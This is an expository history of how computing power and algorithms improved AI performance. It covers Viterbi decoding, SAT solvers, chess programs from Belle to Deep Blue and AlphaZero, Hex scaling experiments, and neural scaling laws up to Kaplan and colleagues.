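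The Viterbi algorithm works through the slices in order. It stores a score for each of the 100 states in the first slice. For each state in the second slice, it tries all 100 predecessors and records the one that gives the best score, along with the score itself. This takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 operations, and the program does the same for every later slice. After the last slice, it picks the state with the best score and traces the recorded predecessors back to the first slice. With N = 100 states and T = 50 slices, the total is about N²·T = 500,000 operations. A machine that performed a million operations a second would need half a second, while a search through all 10^100 sequences would take it more than 10^86 years.

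The answer is exact because, when two partial sequences end in the same state at the same slice, everything that follows contributes the same factors to both. The worse one can never overtake the better, so the program can drop it. Alpha–beta pruning also preserves the exact answer, but its running time still grows exponentially with search depth, while the Viterbi algorithm's grows in proportion to the length of the recording. With ten times the compute, an exhaustive search could handle half a slice more, and the Viterbi algorithm could handle a recording ten times as long. The general technique of solving each overlapping subproblem once and storing the result is called dynamic programming. Andrew Viterbi, an engineer, published his version in 1967 for decoding messages sent over noisy channels, five years before Lighthill's survey.

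The program is this fast because the model assumes that each state depends only on the one before it. If each state depended on the previous two, the program would have to keep a best sequence for every pair of states, and the work would rise to 50 million operations. If it depended on the previous three, the work would rise to 5 billion. The work still grows exponentially with the number of previous states the model includes, but no longer exponentially with the length of the speech. Real sentences contain long-range connections, so the assumption is false as a description of language, but it proved good enough for transcription.

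In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM learned the probabilities from large collections of text, as Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* recounts. The best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself in an antitrust case. A program with estimates of which words tend to follow which can transcribe "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" without working out that "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. Most language researchers at the time believed that a program needed knowledge of the world to handle such sentences.

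By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000. A vocabulary of that size has 25 million ordered pairs of words, which is a lot to estimate, but the number of pairs grows only as the square of the vocabulary size. A program can also build words from a few dozen speech sounds, so it does not have to learn each new word from scratch for every speaker. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking was producing usable transcripts of continuous speech on home computers.

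Faster computers mattered a great deal in speech recognition. IBM's mainframe took a night to process each sentence. If a night is eight hours and a sentence takes five seconds to say, keeping up with the speaker required a machine nearly 6,000 times as fast. That speed-up would have let an exhaustive search over a 5,000-word vocabulary handle sequences only about one word longer, but with dynamic programming and some further pruning, a similar speed-up could turn a laboratory system into a product.

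### Where the hard formulas are

Dynamic programming needs a problem that breaks into overlapping pieces. SAT in general does not break up so neatly, and programs for it still have to search. They usually take the formula as a set of clauses, the lists of alternatives that resolution also uses. 3-SAT, in which every clause has three alternatives, is NP-complete. With at most two alternatives per clause, the problem can be solved in time proportional to the formula's length.

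Davis and Putnam's 1960 method removed variables one at a time by merging clauses, and produced too many clauses to manage. Two years later Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland replaced it with backtracking search. Their program picks a variable, sets it to true and simplifies the formula. If a clause has only one alternative left, the program makes that alternative true. If a clause has none left, it returns to its last choice and tries the other value.

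Tests of such programs were often misleading. In 1979 Allen Goldberg proved that backtracking solves one family of random formulas in polynomial time on average. Four years later John Franco and Marvin Paull showed that a few random guesses would almost always solve these formulas, so Goldberg's result reflected how easy the formulas were more than how well backtracking works. Cook and Mitchell add that most published experiments had used easy formulas. Programs could solve some with thousands of variables after backtracking only two or three times.

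Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, looked for hard formulas by generating random 3-SAT formulas and varying the ratio of clauses to variables. Backtracking solved most formulas very quickly below a ratio of about 3, and formulas above about 6 were only moderately difficult. The work required peaked sharply at a ratio of about 4.3, close to the point where half the formulas are satisfiable.

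Intuitively, formulas with few clauses are easy because they have many solutions, and the program soon finds one. When there are many clauses, contradictions turn up after a few choices and rule out whole branches. Near the peak, solutions are scarce, and the program may make many more choices before it detects a wrong one. Any given assignment satisfies a random three-part clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions for n variables and c·n clauses is 2^n·(7/8)^(cn). Once c exceeds 5.19, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable. The observed transition comes at a lower ratio, and the best estimate that Cook and Mitchell quote for formulas with 2,000 variables is 4.24.

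These experiments also showed how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem, a measurement that Lighthill and his critics had lacked. Crawford and Auton (1996) found that the work done by their refined backtracking program on n variables grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the peak and about 2^(n/68) at higher ratios. Both rates are exponential and count as an "explosion", but ten times the compute lets the program handle about 65 more variables at the first rate and 226 at the second, against 3.3 for a program that tries every assignment, which is also exponential.

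A program can solve larger problems if it gives up the guarantee of an answer. WalkSAT, by Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and Bram Cohen, can find a solution to a formula but cannot prove that none exists. It starts from a random assignment and picks a clause that the assignment violates. It then flips one of that clause's variables, chosen either at random or to leave the most clauses satisfied, and repeats. Near the critical ratio, backtracking was impractically slow on many formulas with much more than 400 variables. WalkSAT solved about half of the 2,000-variable formulas near that ratio, probably most of the ones that had a solution, in about an hour each.

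### Remembering why a branch failed

Ordinary backtracking doesn't record why a choice failed, so it can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not a, or not c, or x" and "not a, or not c, or not x". A program sets a to true, makes 20 choices about other variables, then sets c to true. Now x must be true to satisfy the first clause and false to satisfy the second, so the program changes c. But whenever it later revises one of the 20 choices, it may set c to true again and hit the same contradiction, in the worst case about a million times.

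A clause-learning solver looks for the cause of the failure, which here is the combination of a and c. It adds the clause "not a, or not c", and from then on it makes c false as soon as a is true. It can also jump back over the 20 irrelevant choices in one step. Robinson's resolution rule gives the same clause when it merges the two original clauses and drops x. Unlike early resolution programs, the newer solvers merge only clauses that have just taken part in a contradiction, and they regularly delete learned clauses that seem to be of little use.

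In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tried to measure how much such ideas had contributed and how much faster computers had. They ran six solvers, three dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas from a wide range of sources. For comparison, they also ran programs that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks.

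| Solvers | Formulas solved, 1999 computer | Formulas solved, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three from 1996–2003, average | 53 | 80 |
| Three from 2016–2019, average | 94 | 191 |
| Knuth's plain backtracking | 6 | 4 |
| Knuth's clause learning | 31 | 98 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new one. The two teams tied at 124 when counting the formulas that at least one solver in the team solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. Starting from 53 formulas, better hardware alone adds 27 and better algorithms alone add 41, but together they add 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

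Knuth's programs bear most directly on Lighthill's claim that the explosion cancels out increases in computer power. Twenty years of faster hardware brought no measurable improvement to plain backtracking, as Lighthill described, but the same change of computer tripled the score of clause learning. Plain backtracking also benefited once a separate program had simplified the formulas, going from 4 to 45.

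The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Developers had long used this test set to tune their solvers, which favours the newer ones, and modern solvers are built for modern machines. MapleSat19, for example, came first on the 2019 computer but was the weakest of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues warn that other test sets might give different results.

Clause learning has not abolished the explosion either. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables, large random 3-SAT formulas almost never have a short resolution proof that they are unsatisfiable. A clause-learning solver in effect produces a resolution proof, so its running time on unsatisfiable formulas of this kind must grow exponentially, whatever choices it makes. Cryptographers depend on a similar difficulty, that of splitting a large number into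 two prime factors. This task can be translated into SAT, and Cook and Mitchell proposed it as a challenge for solvers because they expected solvers to do badly on it. Practical formulas often have regularities that a solver can exploit, but Fichte and colleagues note that there is no good theory of which ones matter.

### Scoring Lighthill's claims

Lighthill had thought the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach". From the mid-1980s Bell Labs trained neural networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. In 1996 the technology went into NCR's commercial cheque readers. Digits are handwritten characters, though they are easier to recognise than a page of joined-up writing. A grid of 20 by 20 black or white dots can show 2^400 different images, about as many as Shannon's count of chess games. The network processes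 each image with a fixed amount of arithmetic, which depends on the network's size, and never searches through the possible images.

Translation took longer. Lighthill doubted that translation programs would become versatile enough to sell, because they seemed to need detailed knowledge of every subject they translated. In the late 1980s IBM applied its statistical methods for speech recognition to translation, and by about 1992 trained models were replacing hand-written rules in mainstream language research. Programs now translate web pages on almost any subject, though no programmer has written down the facts about those subjects.

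| Lighthill's claim in 1972 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Faster computers do little for general, unguided search | Held |
| Programs can learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary | Failed by 1984 |
| Recognition of handwritten characters is out of reach | Failed by 1996, for digits |
| Versatile, commercially valuable translation is unlikely | Failed, after decades |
| General systems that learn over a large knowledge base will not appear in the 20th century | Held |

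He also predicted that AI would split into specialities tied to their applications, which is largely what happened over the following decades. IBM did not regard its speech group as doing AI. When attendance at AI conferences recovered in the early 2010s, it was spread over about a dozen meetings, whereas two had once dominated.

Lighthill's mistake about speech and language was to treat learning as another search through combinations. His observation that programs succeed only with a great deal of detailed knowledge has held up better. IBM's recogniser contained that much knowledge about English, but programmers didn't have to enter it by hand because it came from counting words in documents written for other purposes. Adding more knowledge mostly required more text and computer time.

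## Chess, where search had a measured curve, 1977–2022

In the late 1970s chess programmers began to compare how well their programs played with how much computing the programs did, the kind of measurement that Lighthill and his critics had lacked. According to Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000), James Gillogly and Monroe Newborn independently published the first comparisons in 1978. The chess record is the main evidence against the claim that symbolic AI never had a measured relationship between computing and performance.

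Chess suited such measurements because players already had a numerical scale of strength. The Elo system gives each player a rating. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%. The expected score rises to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. A player needs about 2,200 points to count as a master in the United States. Garry Kasparov, the world champion for much of the period, was rated roughly 2,800.

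### A hundred points per doubling

Newborn compared the tournament ratings of various programs with the number of positions each examined in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move. He suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program, one that examines every move to a given depth, would raise its rating by 100 points. But the programs he compared, which searched about four to six plies deep, had different authors and scoring formulas, so some of the faster programs' advantage may have come from better programming.

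Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories removed this difficulty by playing a program against copies of itself. From 1977 he and Joe Condon built Belle, a brute-force chess machine with its own circuits for generating moves and scoring positions. Its speed rose from 200 positions a second, as software alone, to about 160,000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In a playoff for the 1980 computer world championship, Belle beat Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that selected moves as Shannon had recommended. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge.

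Thompson's first experiment paired copies of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply, from three plies against four up to seven against eight. Each pair played 20 games. The four-ply copy scored 16 points against the three-ply copy, a lead of about 240 rating points, and the five-ply copy scored 14.5 against the four-ply copy, a lead of about 170. The average gain over all five matches was 246 rating points per ply, with no sign of a decline at greater depths. In the second experiment, Condon and Thompson played six copies, searching four to nine plies, against one another in every combination. The average gain over these 15 matches, 300 games in all, was 217 rating points per ply.

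The branching factor connects Newborn's figure, which refers to speed, with Thompson's, which refers to depth. For Belle the effective branching factor was about 5.5, a little below 5.9, the best that alpha–beta pruning achieves when b is 35. (Belle also saved work by storing positions it had already searched.) One more ply therefore took 5.5 times as much computing, or log 5.5 / log 2 ≈ 2.46 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, a ply should be worth about 246 points, which Condon and Thompson rounded to 250. The first experiment's average matches this almost exactly, but with so few games the close match is partly luck.

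### Real diminishing returns, or too few games

In the second experiment, the gains fell below the predicted line once ratings passed about 2,000 points. Ken Thompson believed the decline was real. Recalling the work in 2005, he said the curve would eventually level off, but his machines were still on its steep part and he could not tell where it would bend. The curve must level off at some point because no program can play better than perfectly.

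The writer Gwern Branwen suspects that Belle's ratings were not flattening out. He points out that the experimenters were short of computing time, and that Thompson never seems to have returned to the question after the 1980s and considered no formula beyond a fixed number of points per ply. He thinks people who work with such systems often mistake a logarithmic curve for a plateau. However, Thompson and Condon compared ratings with search depth, and a rating that grows logarithmically with compute grows linearly with depth. Belle's results fell below that straight line, so Branwen can be right only if the shortfall was due to chance.

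Chance could easily have produced it. Applying Heinz's formula for confidence limits to the score of 14.5 out of 20 gives a true advantage between about 20 and 430 points. Heinz concluded that none of the seven self-play experiments published up to 1997 had reliably measured the differences in strength, and that a test for diminishing returns needs at least 1,000 games per match. Arsenault (1999), in *Suggested chess experiment*, proposed the same design to an online discussion group and thought that about 16 games per match might be enough.

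Heinz then ran a large enough experiment, with the commercial program Fritz 6. Haworth (2002) gives the completed results, with 3,000 games in every match:

| Search depths in plies | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 |
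| 10 against 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 |

Before the last games were finished, Heinz could already say with 95% confidence that the gains from deeper search were smaller at greater depths. Haworth's reanalysis, *Self-play*, found that the statistical evidence was stronger than Heinz had first thought.

Much of the decline comes from draws. In the match between six and five plies, the deeper copy won 4.2 games for each one it lost. The ratio was the same in the match between ten and nine plies, but the rating gain was 44 points lower because almost half the games were drawn. The ratio dropped only in the last two matches, to about three to one. As two players approach perfect play, they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit, and most experts believe that a perfectly played game is a draw. The rating scale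 therefore understates real differences near the top, but the deeper copy's ability to win also declines.

Tests with another program, Houdini 3, showed the same decline when search was measured in positions examined. Doubling the number from 2,000 to 4,000 per move gained 303 points, while doubling it from two million to four million gained only 79. Together, these results favour Ken Thompson's reading over Branwen's. They cannot show that Belle's own gains had begun to shrink, but they make it likely that a straight line fitted to its early results would have overestimated the gains from further search.

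### From Belle to Deep Blue

Thompson had also extrapolated his curve in the early 1980s. He estimated, by what he later described as a very rough calculation, that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be comparable with the best human players, though it might not win the title. Belle was then searching about eight plies, and it earned a US master rating in 1983. To climb from 2,200 points to about 2,800 in four or five plies, a program would need to gain 120 to 150 points per ply. At 250 points per ply, it would have reached 2,800 before the eleventh ply, so Thompson's estimate was much more cautious.

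In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It could examine 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many as Belle. With a branching factor of 5.5, that speed adds log 1,250 / log 5.5 ≈ 4.2 plies, for a depth of about 12. This is only an estimate from the two speeds, and Deep Blue searched promising lines more deeply than others. Still, the result was close to what Thompson had expected of a machine at that depth. He had claimed only that it would be "comparable", though a six-game match is weak evidence of a rating.

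The simple rule of 100 points per doubling would have been less accurate. A 1,250-fold increase is 10.3 doublings, so starting from Belle's 2,200 points, the rule predicts a rating of about 3,230, far above Kasparov's. When IBM's engineers planned their hardware, they assumed 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, which gives 2,820. Deep Blue also had a more elaborate scoring formula than Belle, so speed alone probably accounted for even less of the gain.

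Turning a forecast of depth into a date requires a guess at how fast computers will improve. At a 1984 conference, a panel discussed when a computer would become the unassailed expert on chess. Marsland, who took part, records that Newborn said five years, Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt said about the end of the century, and Ken Thompson said only that it was inevitable eventually. Marsland himself said never, or not until the limits of human skill were known. By Newborn's own rule, a master-level machine needed six more doublings in speed to reach Kasparov's rating, so his five-year forecast required speeds to double every ten months. They doubled about every 20 months between Belle in 1980 and Deep Blue in 1997, and Scherzer and Hyatt's forecast came closest.

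### How much of the progress came from computing power

The chess record is long enough to study how much of the improvement came from faster machines and how much from better programs. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, as the computing power grew by a factor of 10^8. (Neil Thompson, the first author, is an MIT researcher, not the Thompson who designed Belle.) On average, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and the figure for 104 Go programs was 246.

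Converted to a common unit, the main estimates look like this:

| Measurement | Rating points per doubling of computing |
|---|---|
| Newborn, different programs in tournaments | 100 |
| Belle, first experiment | 100 |
| Belle, second experiment | 88 |
| TechMate, 6,882 games against itself (1988) | 156 |
| Zugzwang, 450 games against itself (1994) | 109 |
| Deep Blue's planners | 60 |
| Thompson and colleagues, chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 |
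| Thompson and colleagues, Go programs | 74 |

The highest figures come from programs that played against copies of themselves. The copy that searches deeper evaluates positions the same way as its opponent but looks further ahead, so self-play may exaggerate the gain against other opponents. The lower figures also cover stronger programs, which gain less from a doubling.

Neil Thompson and his co-authors report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance in chess and 49% in Go. These percentages measure how closely the programs cluster around a straight line, not the share of progress due to hardware. In chess the two are about the same. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained annually. In Go, computing power doubled every year after 1990, which would add about 74 points a year,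 compared with a long-run average gain of 84. By that reckoning, hardware accounts for most of the progress in Go as well. The 49% reflects the fact that programs with similar computing power often differed widely in strength.

Neither calculation can fully separate the effect of hardware from that of ideas, because both improved over the same decades. Any advance that arrived alongside faster hardware shows up in the fitted line as an effect of computing power. The paper mentions an estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single home computer of 1994. Such a machine could examine only a few thousand positions a second, against Deep Blue's 200 million. Algorithms must therefore have contributed much more than the remaining 12%. The experiments on SAT solvers also suggested that algorithms contributed substantially.

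Thompson and colleagues emphasize that computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. This is partly because the rating scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten (ignoring draws), so the odds are proportional to 10^(r/400), where r is the rating. If r rises by 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute C, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as C^(242/400), or about C^0.6. A linear rise in rating with the logarithm of compute is therefore a power law in playing strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes for game-playing neural networks. This is the same form as a scaling law for loss, and on these figures doubling the odds takes about three times the compute. It is hard to compare that with the compute needed to halve a loss, since nobody knows how many rating points a given fall in loss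 is worth.

### A learned evaluation

Until then, every strong chess program had scored positions with a formula that people had written and tuned. Lighthill had considered this formula the real source of a program's skill. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the approach had failed in Go because nobody could find a good enough formula. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge positions partly from records of games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing itself.

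*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. Programmers gave it only the rules of the games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each legal move, which guides the search, and a value v between −1 and +1, which predicts the result. The probabilities replace the rules for ordering moves, and the value replaces the scoring formula.

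The program also replaces alpha–beta with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines of play from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that have a high probability according to the network, have led to good values so far, and have rarely been tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into the moves that led there. After exploring many lines, the program plays a move it has visited often.

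Training starts from random parameters and uses the search to improve the network. Because the search looks ahead, its choice of moves, written π, is usually better than the network's first guess p. At the end of each game the result z is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term shrinks as the network predicts the result better, and the second as its guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred. The improved network guides a better search in the next games, which provides better examples in turn.

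AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the training games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%. That is equivalent to a lead of 100 rating points, as much as Newborn had expected from one doubling of speed. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, and Stockfish examined 70 million. This ratio does not measure a saving in compute, because a network needs far more arithmetic per position than a hand-written formula and the two programs ran on different hardware. Silver and colleagues compare AlphaZero's selective search with the one Shannon proposed in 1950. They also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the learned evaluation changed how much playing strength rose with search, as well as the strength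 it started from.

### Trading training for search

AlphaZero can use compute both to train its network and to search during a game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the effects of both in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, and changing the board size varies its difficulty. Jones borrowed his method from scaling laws already published for language models, so his work shows what happens when search and deep learning are combined but is little evidence of what earlier researchers could have known.

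Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. He played these against one another and compared the best ones with a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same S-shaped curve. With too little compute, no network beat random play. The rating then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at perfect play.

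A program with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones mentions a simple model that gives the same result, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute makes two thirds of the draws, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest number. This model gives a gain of exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, somewhat less than the 500 he measured. He says the resemblance may be a coincidence, but it suggests one way a complicated game could produce a smooth curve.

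Each increase of one in the board's side length multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. This growth is still exponential, but much slower than a count of positions would suggest. From a 3 × 3 board to a 9 × 9 board, the compute grows by a factor of 7^6, or about 118,000, while the number of ways to mark each cell as empty, black or white grows by a factor of 3^72, or about 2 × 10^34. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as Jones added more small boards to the fit. He had wondered whether there would be sudden jumps when a program discovered some key insight, but he found none. He cautions that this smoothness may be peculiar to Hex.

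Training compute and search compute could be traded for each other. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search, until it needed no search at all. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation for the trade is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all of them. Training happens once, while search happens at every move, so the better choice depends on how often people will use the program. Developers of language models later faced a similar choice.

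Such curves are less certain when extended to larger games. Neumann and Gros found similar curves for the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). When they extended their formula to AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, both systems fell well below the predicted best performance. If the formula holds for chess and Go, DeepMind should have trained networks up to 100 times as large with the same compute. But the formula may not apply to games with more possible moves and different winning conditions.

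### One game with exact rules

By the 1980s, symbolic AI had a relationship between computing power and performance in chess that was good enough to plan a machine with, and Deep Blue's engineers used it that way. Unlike with loss curves, the human champion was rated on the same scale as the programs, so anyone extending the line could estimate how much computing power a program would need to match him.

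The curve was a limited guide to AI in general because it measured only chess. Chess has exact rules, both players can see the whole board, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A program can play as many test games as time allows, and nobody has to judge the quality of its answers. Translation and most office work have none of these advantages. Marsland justified work on chess by asking how anyone could trust computers with uncertain decisions if they could not even handle a problem of perfect knowledge. By that argument, failure at chess would be a reason to doubt computers on harder problems, but success would be only weak evidence that they could solve them. Silver and colleagues observed that strong programs like Deep Blue could not be applied to other problems without a great deal of human work.

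The curve measured in chess did not extend to Go. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took 19. Twenty years of chess measurements could not have corrected his estimate, because they came from programs that already had a workable formula for scoring positions, and nobody yet knew how to make one for Go.

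## Measuring how learning improves with data and compute, 1993–2023

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had far more possible designs for their digit-reading neural networks than they had time to train, a different kind of combinatorial explosion. Training one promising design on their full collection of 60,000 digits took three weeks. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues therefore tried to predict from small samples how well a design would do if trained on the full collection.

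A learning curve plots a program's error against the number of examples it has learned from. Cortes and colleagues assumed that the error on new digits falls towards a floor a as the number of examples l grows:

test error = a + b/l^α

The error on the training examples approaches the same floor from below, as a − b/l^α, because a network can fit a few examples more closely than it can fit many. The two errors add up to 2a, twice the floor. Their difference is 2b/l^α, which forms a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the researchers could find the exponent without first guessing the floor.

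They tried the method on a modified version of LeNet, the laboratory's existing network. Training the new design on up to 12,000 digits gave them three measurements, from which they predicted that its error after training on the full collection would be less than half that of the old network. They then trained it on the full collection for the three weeks, and the measured error was close to the prediction. The developers had used a measured input–output relationship for a learning program to decide how to use computer time. But it covered one narrow task, and they extrapolated to only about five times as much data.

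### A billion words for a grammar checker

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker and had to choose between designing better algorithms and collecting more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tried collecting more text. Their programs chose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so the researchers only had to hide a word and let the program guess it. Language models later took their training examples from text in much the same way, but for every word.

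Banko and Brill trained four learning algorithms on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They tested the algorithms on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words.

That kind of rise must eventually stop, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A power law in the error rate avoids this problem and can look much the same over a limited range. For "then" and "than", the error fell from 3.8% with a million words to 1.2% with a billion, an exponent of about 0.16. For "among" and "between", it fell from 18% to 10%, an exponent of about 0.09. These exponents are rough because each comes from only two points, but they suggest that very similar tasks can improve at quite different rates.

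The extra text also had to be labelled correctly. In another experiment, Banko and Brill started with a million correctly labelled words and let the programs label more text themselves, keeping only the labels on which ten classifiers agreed. Accuracy on "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 83.4% with ten million words, then fell to 82.5% with 500 million.

### One shape, different exponents

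In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues asked whether learning curves had the same shape in very different fields. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, they used about 50 years of graphics-processor time. For each task, they divided the training data into portions, each about twice the size of the last, across two or three orders of magnitude, and searched for the network size that did best on each portion.

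The error followed a power law in every field. The table lists the exponents and the increase in data that would halve the error if it had no lower limit.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
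| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Classifying images | First guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Classifying images | First five guesses wrong | 0.488 | 4 times |

Theorists had mostly derived exponents of 0.5 or 1, so learning was slower than expected, especially for language. The last two rows come from the same networks and pictures and differ only in what counts as an error, so an exponent depends on how a task is scored as well as on the task itself.

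Better network designs lowered the error but left the exponent almost unchanged. For next-word prediction, two quite different designs gave exponents within about 1% of each other. This made small experiments more useful, because a design with lower error on a small dataset would probably also have lower error on a large one. But researchers knew of no design that would make the curve steeper.

Hestness and colleagues divided a typical learning curve into three regions. In the first, a program has very little data and does no better than guessing. Their image classifiers stayed in this region until they had about 25 pictures of each kind of object. In the second, the power-law region, error falls predictably as data increases. In the third, the curve levels off at an error that more data cannot remove, for instance because some test examples are mislabeled. The researchers observed this last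 region only in toy problems, so they could not tell where it begins for language or speech.

With the largest portions of data, errors were often above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign that they had chosen poor training settings, searched for better ones, and usually closed much of the gap. This is a reasonable way to look for the best achievable error, since a badly tuned network is poor evidence about the limits of learning. But it also makes a real bend in the trend hard to recognise, because researchers first respond to a point above the line by tuning until it moves closer.

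### Three laws for language models

Hestness and colleagues had measured the effects of data and network size. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended such work by predicting error from data and model size together. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, added compute in January 2020. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), their results for language, obtained at a much larger scale, closely matched the earlier work.

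Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all later language models. The text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated favourably. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to almost the whole collection. Compute varied over eight orders of magnitude.

They fitted a separate law for each resource:

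L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10^19 operations each). Each law applies when the other resources are plentiful. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first law gives a loss of (58,700)^0.076, or about 2.30. Doubling the model's size would lower the loss by about 5%. The large constants depend on how the researchers divided text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning.

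Adding more of one resource soon stops helping when another runs short. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula combining model size (N) and dataset size (D), which implies that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting. Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text. The formula fitted well except for the smallest dataset, which was so small that the model read all of it in 40 parameter updates.

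A network's total size affected its loss far more than details of its design, such as its shape. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

The estimated exponent for compute depended on the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before each update of its parameters. The original runs, all with the same batch size, gave 0.057. The researchers then estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a better batch size and got 0.050, which they recommended for predictions. This correction hardly changes the slope on a chart, but it makes a large difference in long extrapolations. Halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute at 0.057 and about a million times at 0.050.

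### Advice on spending a budget

Developers could also use the laws to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs compute C ≈ 6ND, and a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model about 29 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text.

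*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice seems odd given the separate laws for data and parameters, because doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters does. The explanation is that a larger model is more sample-efficient, meaning it reaches a given loss after training on fewer tokens, so its training can stop sooner.

Researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that stopping about 10% above the final loss uses compute more efficiently. A model 2.7 times as large could then reach the same loss as a smaller model trained to within 2% of its final loss, with 65% less compute.

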